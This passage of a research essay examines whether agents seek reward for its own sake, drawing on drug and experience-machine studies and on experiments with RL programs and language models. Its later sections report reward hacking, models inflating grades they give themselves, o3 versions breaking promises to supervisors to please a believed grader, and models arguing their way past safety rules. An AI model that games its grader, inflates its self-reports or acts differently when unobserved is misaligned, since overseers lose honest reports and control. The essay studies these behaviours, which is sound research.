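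The experiments also don't show that the rats cared about something other than reward. Sweetness is itself a reward, and a rat that picks saccharin may be picking the larger or faster one. Saccharin tastes like sugar but provides no nourishment, so both levers offer a kind of false reward. The result with social company is more relevant to a designer of brain-like agents, because it suggests that a social drive can compete with a drug when another animal is immediately available.

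People with a serious drug habit also sometimes turn drugs down. In *Alternative reinforcers differentially modify cocaine self-administration by humans*, Carl Hart and colleagues (2000) recruited regular cocaine smokers who were not looking for treatment. In a hospital ward, they repeatedly chose between a dose of cocaine and either $5 in cash or a $5 shopping voucher. They often turned down the cocaine, especially when the dose was small, and did so more often for cash than for the voucher.

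The volunteers faced no risk of arrest and knew what they were getting, so neither concern explains their choices. But a volunteer who chose $5 in cash could spend it on cocaine after leaving the hospital. The preference for cash over vouchers fits this explanation, though cash is also more useful for almost everything else. A cleaner experiment would offer something the volunteers valued but could not exchange for the drug.

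### Food, and pleasure from meditation

People pursue some pleasures for their own sake without becoming addicts. A diet drink gives the taste of sugar without the calories that presumably made sweetness rewarding, and many people eat dessert when they are no longer hungry. Like Turner's pizza eaters, who would choose the pleasure without the pizza, these people seem to have something close to a weak wireheading drive. But they may want only the taste, not the reward signal that follows it, just as one of the trash robots wanted only its button pressed. To tell the difference, we would have to offer people the signal without the taste, which nobody can do cleanly.

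The reward from food also has a built-in limit. As people fill up, the same meal becomes less rewarding, so few of them organise their lives around eating even though good food is cheap and legal. This is similar to the cap on the signal's value in the trash example. A brain-like agent would have such a limit only if its designers wrote one into its reward function, and an agent that set the signal directly would bypass both the function and the limit.

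Meditation is a closer test than drugs because it avoids most of their harms. Some experienced meditators say they can enter states called jhanas, which Buddhist texts describe as deep concentration accompanied at first by intense pleasure. Michael Hagerty and colleagues (2013), in *Case Study of Ecstatic Meditation*, scanned the brain of one such meditator and reported increased activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system. They interpreted this as a person stimulating their own reward system by mental effort alone.

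In *Nick Cammarata on Jhana* (2022), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander discusses an AI researcher who described jhana as more pleasurable than sex but did not crave it. Alexander found this puzzling, since ordinary ideas about reinforcement suggest that anyone who could produce such pleasure would do little else. If the report is accurate, it is a better counterexample to those ideas than abstaining from cocaine, because the meditator has tried the state, can return to it without any downside, and still spends most of the day on other things.

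This doesn't necessarily show that people care little about the reward signal. The pleasure may not be the reward signal, if Byrnes is right that the brain handles the two separately. The state may also stop producing prediction errors once the meditator expects it, so its value would stop growing. Entering it takes effort, and the pleasure may fade as concentration deepens. The people who reach it are also unusual, because they have often practised for years in a tradition that warns against attachment to pleasure. Someone who wanted only the pleasure might have given up early.

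One brain scan and a collection of personal reports are not enough to choose between these explanations. Researchers could get better evidence by teaching the technique to people with no interest in Buddhism and recording, over several years, how much they used it and what they gave up to make time for it. If most of them used it occasionally, that would be good evidence that safe access to intense pleasure doesn't usually take over a person's life.

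### Nozick's experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. Scientists would stimulate a person's brain so that the person believed they were writing a great novel or making a friend, while they were actually floating in a tank with electrodes attached. To remove practical reasons for refusing, Nozick added that others could plug in too, so nobody would need to stay outside to look after them.

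Nozick thought that people would refuse to plug into the experience machine because they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it. If so, people judge the machine by what they value now, as a current-value planner would. However, the machine feeds false information to the senses, so it is closer to Ring and Orseau's delusion box than to a wire that delivers reward directly to the reward circuit.

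In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Dan Weijers (2014) asked university students whether they would plug into Nozick's experience machine, and 84% declined. But some worried about things the scenario had ruled out, such as the machine breaking down. Students may also have refused because of status quo bias, a preference for keeping things as they are, since plugging in would mean giving up the life they had.

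In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, Felipe De Brigard (2010) tested for this bias by asking students to imagine learning that they were already plugged into a machine by mistake and that their whole life so far had been a simulation. He asked whether they would stay or return to reality. He told some students nothing about their real life, some that they were really prisoners, and others that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

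| What students learned about their real life | Would stay in the machine | Would return to reality |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 54% |
| They are in a maximum-security prison | 87% | 13% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

Only about half of De Brigard's participants, who imagined they were already in the machine, chose to leave, even when a life of wealth awaited them outside. If contact with reality had mattered to them more than anything else, nearly all should have left. De Brigard concluded that attachment to the familiar life explains Nozick's result at least as well as attachment to reality. We can roughly estimate how many people would choose reality if familiarity played no part. In Weijers's version, 84% chose reality from outside the machine, and in De Brigard's neutral version, 54% chose it from inside. If the starting point shifts choices equally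 in both directions, about 69% would choose reality without its influence. This is only an illustration, because the wording and the students differed between the two experiments.

Weijers tried to remove the bias directly by asking students about a stranger who had spent half his life in the machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Most of the stranger's best experiences had come from the machine. Asked which life would be better for him from then on, the students split almost evenly. Judging for a stranger may create a new problem, because people might want their own achievements to be real and still recommend a pleasant life to someone they don't know.

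In *Nozick's experience machine: An empirical study*, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) asked people about pills as well as the experience machine. In their experiment, 29% of participants said they would enter the machine, 53% would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences, and 89% would take a pill that improved their overall functioning. Much of the resistance to the machine therefore seems to come from the tank and the electrodes, or from leaving ordinary life, since a person who takes the pill can still see their family. The popularity of the functioning pill suggests that people care about more than how they feel, although better functioning would presumably bring pleasant experiences too.

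Neither kind of planner fully explains these results. A pure reward-predicting planner would enter Nozick's machine once it believed the description, but most people say they wouldn't. A current-value planner that cared about real friends should want to leave a simulation in which its friends don't exist, yet about half of De Brigard's students said they would stay. They might have chosen to stay because their values had formed around the people in the simulation. Someone who has loved a simulated sister for 20 years may still love her after learning that she is simulated, and would lose her by leaving.

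All these answers are about imaginary choices, and people may find it easier to refuse a machine that doesn't exist than one they could actually use. Even so, between 16% and 29% of participants accepted the original offer, and about half accepted when the researchers made it less disruptive. People do seem reluctant to choose simulated happiness, but their reluctance is weaker and depends more on the details of the offer than Nozick supposed.

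### How an artificial agent would differ

A brain-like agent might be able to reach its reward circuit much more easily than most people can get cocaine. If it had permission to edit its own memory, it would have the chance every day. Rates of drug use among people who had the opportunity are therefore more relevant to such an agent than the low overall rates. Over half of the middle-aged Americans who had a chance to try cocaine did so.

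Triggering the signal might also be safe for the agent. Changing a number in memory would not damage its body, and there would be no risk of a contaminated dose. The agent could even save a copy of its values, try the signal for an hour and then restore the copy, which would remove much of a current-value planner's reason to refuse. But during that hour the agent might come to value the signal so much that it deleted the copy.

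Human social drives may be harder to replace. Many people avoid drugs because they would be ashamed or because addiction would hurt someone they love. The rats that chose company over heroin did so only because company was rewarding to them. Designers could write social drives into an agent's reward function, but nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. Without social drives, the agent would lack some of the desires that compete with the reward signal in people. It might have other competing desires, such as a desire to finish its work, and these might be stronger than comparable desires in people.

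The comparison with human drug use can also make an agent look more dangerous than it would be. Drugs act on many parts of the brain and can cause withdrawal, but an agent's reward signal need not have these effects. People also evolved reward circuits that outside chemicals can easily reach, whereas a designer could make an agent's signal much harder to reach, at least until the agent became capable enough to get around its protections.

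Even a low rate of wireheading could matter, because one capable agent may do more harm than one person with an addiction. If 15.4% of American adults have tried cocaine and 20.9% of users become dependent, about 3% of adults have been or will become dependent on it. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from surveys done many years apart. If 3% of agents developed an equally strong desire for their reward signal, and each agent had learned its values separately, the chance that at least one of 100 agents had the desire would be about 95%.

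Copies of a single trained agent, unlike people, would start with the same values, so either nearly all of them would want the reward signal or nearly none would. A company that deployed a thousand copies could learn a lot about all of them by testing one carefully, but if the test missed the desire, the mistake would apply to all thousand. If the copies kept learning after deployment, their values could diverge, and a test of one would gradually become less informative about the rest.

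## Evidence from learning programs and language models

Researchers can make two copies of a program with the same values, let only one learn from a tempting experience, and compare what the two do next. They could never run this experiment on people. None of the programs in this section is a brain-like agent. Some are much simpler, and others first learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

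### A learner that consults its present values

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) built a program that uses its current values to decide whether to learn from a new experience. They aimed to reduce reward hacking, in which a program earns more reward while doing worse at the intended task, for example by tampering with the reward machinery.

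The program starts as an ordinary model-free learner, which stores its experiences and trains on samples of them. It has a value function and a reward model, which predicts the reward for an action. When a new experience arrives, the program compares the reward with this prediction. If the two are close, it stores the experience and carries on.

If they differ by more than a set amount, the program makes two temporary copies of itself. One trains for a while on the old store, and the other trains for just as long on the store with the new experience added. The program then simulates what each copy would do from the same starting points, and scores each run:

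Score = R₀ + γR₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQₙ

Rₜ is the reward that the reward model predicts at step t of the run, n is the number of steps, and Qₙ is the value function's estimate of all later reward. The reward model and value function keep their current settings during the comparison. If the copy that learned from the new experience scores at least as well as the other copy, the program stores the experience. Otherwise it discards the experience and starts a new episode.

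Suppose a robot that gets a reward of 1 for each piece of trash it puts away finds a button that gives a reward of 50. In the simulation, the copy that never learned about the button puts away ten pieces and scores 10. The copy that did learn about it spends most of its time pressing it and puts away two. The reward model doesn't yet predict any reward for pressing, so this copy scores 2 and the program discards the experience. The score is a sum of predicted rewards, but those predictions don't include the button's reward, so the program behaves like a current-value planner.

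Unlike the cleaning robot in the third check, this program can press the button, receive the reward and keep its old values, because it never learns from the press.

### Seven tasks with a flaw in the reward

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in four small grid worlds and three simulated robots, each with a way to earn reward that the designers did not intend.

| Task | What the designers want | The flaw |
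|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box upward | A cell at the bottom pays an extra 5, and collecting it repeatedly moves the box down |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without taking a forbidden shortcut | The penalty for the shortcut depends on a supervisor who is away half the time |
| Tomato Watering | Water tomatoes as they dry out | A bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Collect diamonds and avoid rocks | A switch changes the reward for a rock from −1 to +10 |
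| Reacher | Move a robot arm to a target | Keeping the arm in one small region for 15 frames pays 50, once |
| Ant | Walk forward on four legs | Strong contact forces at speed trigger a false sensor bonus |
| HalfCheetah | Run forward on two legs | Running fast with the front end low triggers a false sensor bonus |

They compared their program with an ordinary learner, an "oracle" that trained on the intended reward, and a frozen copy that stopped learning before it encountered the flaw. All four started from the same early training, and each ran ten times. The ordinary learners came to exploit the flaws. The program with the check finished about as well as the oracle on every task, although it had no access to the intended reward. On the robot tasks it also did much better than the frozen copy, so it had kept learning useful behavior.

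The ordinary learners had the same early values as the protected program and lost them anyway. So good values that form before an agent encounters an exploit don't necessarily survive the encounter. But these learners could not foresee how an experience would change them, and a brain-like agent with an accurate self-model might be able to.

The check also accepts surprising rewards when they do no harm. In a version of Box Moving where collecting the extra 5 didn't interfere with moving the box up, the program accepted every experience. It performed worse with a cruder check that discarded all surprising rewards, because it lost useful information.

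### What the check needs in order to work

The program must first learn from data that contain no exploit, because otherwise its reward model can't separate progress from cheating. In the grid worlds, Opryshko and colleagues provided such data by removing the flaw at first. In the robot tasks, random movement was enough because it rarely triggered the false bonus. Without any early training in Box Moving, the program did no better than the ordinary learner. After 100 steps of early training, some runs avoided the exploit, and after 300 all ten did, though most had not yet mastered the task. This supports Turner's advice to keep the reward button away from a young agent, and suggests that the delay could be short if the agent then had a check like this one.

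The check protects early values that are wrong as much as good ones. Opryshko and colleagues mention a well-known boat-racing game in which a program learned to circle and collect boosts without ever finishing the course. If the reward model had learned to value boosts, the check would let the program keep circling. For the same reason, the check could also reject an experience the designers meant as a correction.

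A weaker version of the check, which compared the program before and after a single training step, did not reliably prevent hacking. By the time the program's behaviour changed, its value function and reward model already favoured the exploit. The cleaning robot's three harmless-looking presses were a hypothetical example of the same problem. The full check avoids this problem by looking many steps ahead.

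Opryshko and colleagues also tried freezing the reward model and removing the check. This worked as well as the oracle in five of the seven tasks, but failed badly where the frozen model contained errors. In one run with the simulated ant, the program's predicted reward rose far above anything it could have earned, while its walking collapsed. The result fits Byrnes's view that simply stopping an agent's desires from changing is too crude, because the agent can then exploit the mistakes in them.

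In Tomato Watering, the check worked only when the simulation tracked the real tomatoes, since a simulation that treated the bucket's illusion as real would have scored it as a field of watered plants. In most of the other experiments, the program also ran its simulations with the environment's true rules. It succeeded with a learned model in Box Moving too, but a brain-like agent would always have to rely on its own world-model.

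The mathematical guarantee also depends on the score's accuracy. If the score is never more than ε away from a copy's true performance, the check rejects any experience that would lower performance by more than 2ε. If ε is 3 and true performance is 10, the check would always reject an experience that lowered performance to 3, but might accept one that lowered it to 5.

These programs have no concept of a reward circuit, and each learns a single task. They predict their own learning by running their training code on copies of themselves, which gives them a far better self-model than any animal has. The programmers wrote the check, and nothing in ordinary training produced it. The experiments therefore show that present values can block harmful learning if designers build in a check that applies them. The idea that a brain-like agent would develop such a check by itself is an extrapolation.

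### Trained values without a veto

Language models normally have no such veto. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to follow a written constitution with rules such as avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They then rewarded it for breaking those rules.

In one experiment, models were rewarded for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. The original model, which had not learned the constitution, went from an 8% rate of harmful answers on new requests of this kind to 82% in 60 training steps. The models that had learned the constitution had reached only 60% by then, but had nearly caught up after 120 steps. A model that had learned a constitution without the rule against harm was slowed about as much, so the delay did not come from that rule in particular.

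The models with the constitution could still refer to its rules while learning to break them. In 92% of their harmful answers, their reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training. One such argument was that a shiv, an improvised knife, was "just a small weapon".

Khursheed and colleagues measured rule-breaking, not a desire for reward, but their result still matters for the claim that an agent will protect its present values. During this training, a language model can resist only by not producing the rewarded behaviour. Once it does, the training program changes the model whether or not the change fits the model's values.

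### Models that grade themselves

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B practise arithmetic, judging film reviews, and summarising news articles under three reward conditions. In the first, the reward was an outside measure of accuracy. In the second, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the grade was the reward, which gave the model direct control over it.

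A short proof shows that the agent's best strategy in the third condition is to give itself full marks on every answer. Full marks bring a reward of 1, while an honest grade brings at most r, which is below 1 because the answers are imperfect. Full marks therefore bring at least 1 − r more on every answer, and honest grading does not increase later rewards.

When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with around 0.20 under an outside grader. Its grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they had no effect on it. More than half of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and control over the reward accounts for the remaining 0.37 or so. The effect was smaller on the film reviews, where an answer is plainly right or wrong. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic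 while inflating its grades, so a model can inflate its reward and still do its task.

Africa and Ting call this wireheading, because the model controls the measurement that decides its reward. But a model could learn to write "1" after every answer without learning what the number does, because training reinforces any output that brings reward. To find out whether a model wanted the score, a tester could stop the training, tell the model that only an outside grader now counts, and see whether it still gives itself full marks, as it would if it were acting only from habit.

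### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, used beliefs to look for something closer to a desire. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. The run trained o3's capabilities without any safety training, so these versions are not the product OpenAI released.

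Højmark and colleagues made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finishing the task. The researchers used documents because a model might treat such claims in a prompt as false or as a test. They then gave every copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

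| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. The documents about a task-obsessed grader hardly changed this rate, while those about an honest grader cut it to nearly zero. So the model became honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents described the company's leaders as preferring otherwise.

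Another experiment used coding style choices with no moral content, such as whether to use double or single quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly followed the grader over users or developers, though the strength of the trend varied from test to test. As a control, the experimenters set other authorities against each other, with no grader. Preferences among these authorities changed comparatively little during training, which suggests that the later versions had not simply become more responsive to documents in general.

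Højmark and colleagues also applied the method to gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model. As one would expect, the method found a larger average shift in the grader's favour in a version trained to cheat on tests (86 percentage points) than in the original model (33 points).

The promise experiment closely resembles the test proposed for the first check, which is whether a fact about the reward machinery, learned only by reading, can change which plan an agent chooses. Such a fact could change the plan chosen by the late version of o3. This is evidence against assuming that knowledge about reward has no effect on any trained system's choices, as Byrnes's knowledge about cocaine had no effect on his. However, the documents described what a grader likes, and the model may have treated the grader's approval as one more thing it already valued.

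In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the result for o3, but it is evidence against the idea that any amount of reinforcement learning makes a language model care about its grader.

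### More varied training

The amount and variety of training could explain such differences. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. They want to give researchers a shared way to test arguments that are now mostly qualitative.

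An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, proposes the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and illustrates it with a simple model. In the model, each attempt at a task either includes reasoning about reward or relies on a skill specific to that task. Training can favor reasoning about reward because it works better at the start or because it improves faster. Suppose a company runs 1000 training attempts. With a single task, the specific skill gets up to 1000 attempts' worth of practice. With 100 tasks, each specific skill gets about ten, while the habit of working out what the grader will reward can improve on all 1000. Researchers can test this version of the earlier argument about mazes and sonnets.

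The result depends on the assumption in *Physics of RL* that reasoning about reward is a separate skill that gains nothing from knowing the task, which the paper describes as probably unrealistic. One commenter objected that if reward-seeking mostly relies on task-specific skills anyway, a program would do better to improve those. Another pointed out that arithmetic is also useful across many tasks but has nothing to do with seeking reward. The o3 results fit the hypothesis but don't test it, because nobody varied the number of tasks while keeping the amount of training the same.

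### Approval, score and signal

"Reward-seeking" can refer to at least three desires. Suppose a model knows that a bug makes its grader give full marks to an empty file. If the model wants the grader's approval, it submits work the grader would judge good. If it wants a high score, it submits the empty file. If it wants the internal signal, it cares about the score only while the score affects the number used in training, and would rather change that number directly.

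| Study | What it measured | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Opryshko and colleagues | Whether a program learns an exploit | Whether the program represents reward as a goal at all |
| Africa and Ting | Whether a model produces a high score for itself | Whether it wants the score or has a habit |
| Højmark and colleagues | Whether a model follows what it believes a grader rewards | Whether it wants approval or a score, and why |

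None of these studies measured a desire for the internal reward signal. The models received no reward during the contrastive-belief tests, so they could act only on their ideas about a grader. In ordinary language model training, a separate program calculates the reward after the model finishes its answer, and the model usually never sees the number. The situation would be very different for a brain-like agent that could observe its own reward signal.

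Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, suggests "score-seeking" or "grader-sycophancy" as alternative names for reward-seeking, since a model may be trying to please an imagined overseer without thinking about training. Meinke, who worked on the o3 study, also separates reward-seeking from reward hacking. The racing boat hacks its reward without any concept of reward. A coding model that holds back from cheating because a grader might notice is seeking reward, even though it behaves as its designers want, and it might cheat as soon as it believed nobody was checking.

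The o3 study also doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid being changed. The second model is more like the robot that controls its reward button to protect its desire for clean rooms. Both models would follow the grader in the experiment, but only the first would have a reason to keep following it once the grader could no longer change them.

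### What pretraining supplies

Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already learned from human text about exams, bosses, cheating and reward, including arguments about whether AI will seek reward. An agent that learned from scratch would start with none of these ideas. This matters because training can only strengthen behavior that already occurs. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that a trait can become more common because it tends to accompany success, even if the reward function ignores it, but that it cannot become more or less common if no action displays it.

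Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10% of its attempts, and succeeds in 60% of those and 40% of the rest. If each round of training makes attempts more common in proportion to their success, the odds of thinking about the grader grow by half each round. The share of attempts that include such thoughts reaches 20% after two rounds and about 86% after ten. If the share starts at one in 10,000, it is still only about 0.6% after ten rounds, and if it starts at zero, it stays there. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a similar pattern, in which the strongest initial tendencies gain the most.

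*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports similar evidence from a simple decision problem, in which models had to choose between using a familiar key and switching to something else when it failed. Reinforcement learning taught them when to switch if switching succeeded often enough during training. If it succeeded only rarely, training made them rely more on the key and perform worse than before.

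Pretraining could therefore make language models more prone to seek reward than an agent that starts from nothing. Such an agent would form many of its values before it had any concept of reward, and finders keepers would then help protect those values. Training methods may add to the difference, because common ones strengthen every step of a successful attempt, including an early remark about what the grader will check, while a brain-like agent might give most of the credit to whatever it was thinking about just before the reward.

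But pretraining also gives a language model human ideas about honesty and kindness, which can compete with a desire to please the grader. An agent that learned from scratch would have to get anything similar from its reward function. It would also keep learning from reward after deployment, whereas a company usually fixes a language model's weights before releasing it. The two kinds of agent may well differ in both directions, so the o3 figures can't provide an estimate, or even an upper or lower limit, for a brain-like agent.

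Researchers could narrow the gap by removing text about graders and reward from the pretraining data, then repeating the contrastive-belief test after the same reinforcement learning. If later versions still came to follow the grader, the tendency would depend less on what people had written about graders and reward. An agent that had never learned language could not take that test, because the test uses documents to instill beliefs. Testers would have to use something like the disconnected button instead, and let the agent learn from experience that its reward no longer depends on its work.
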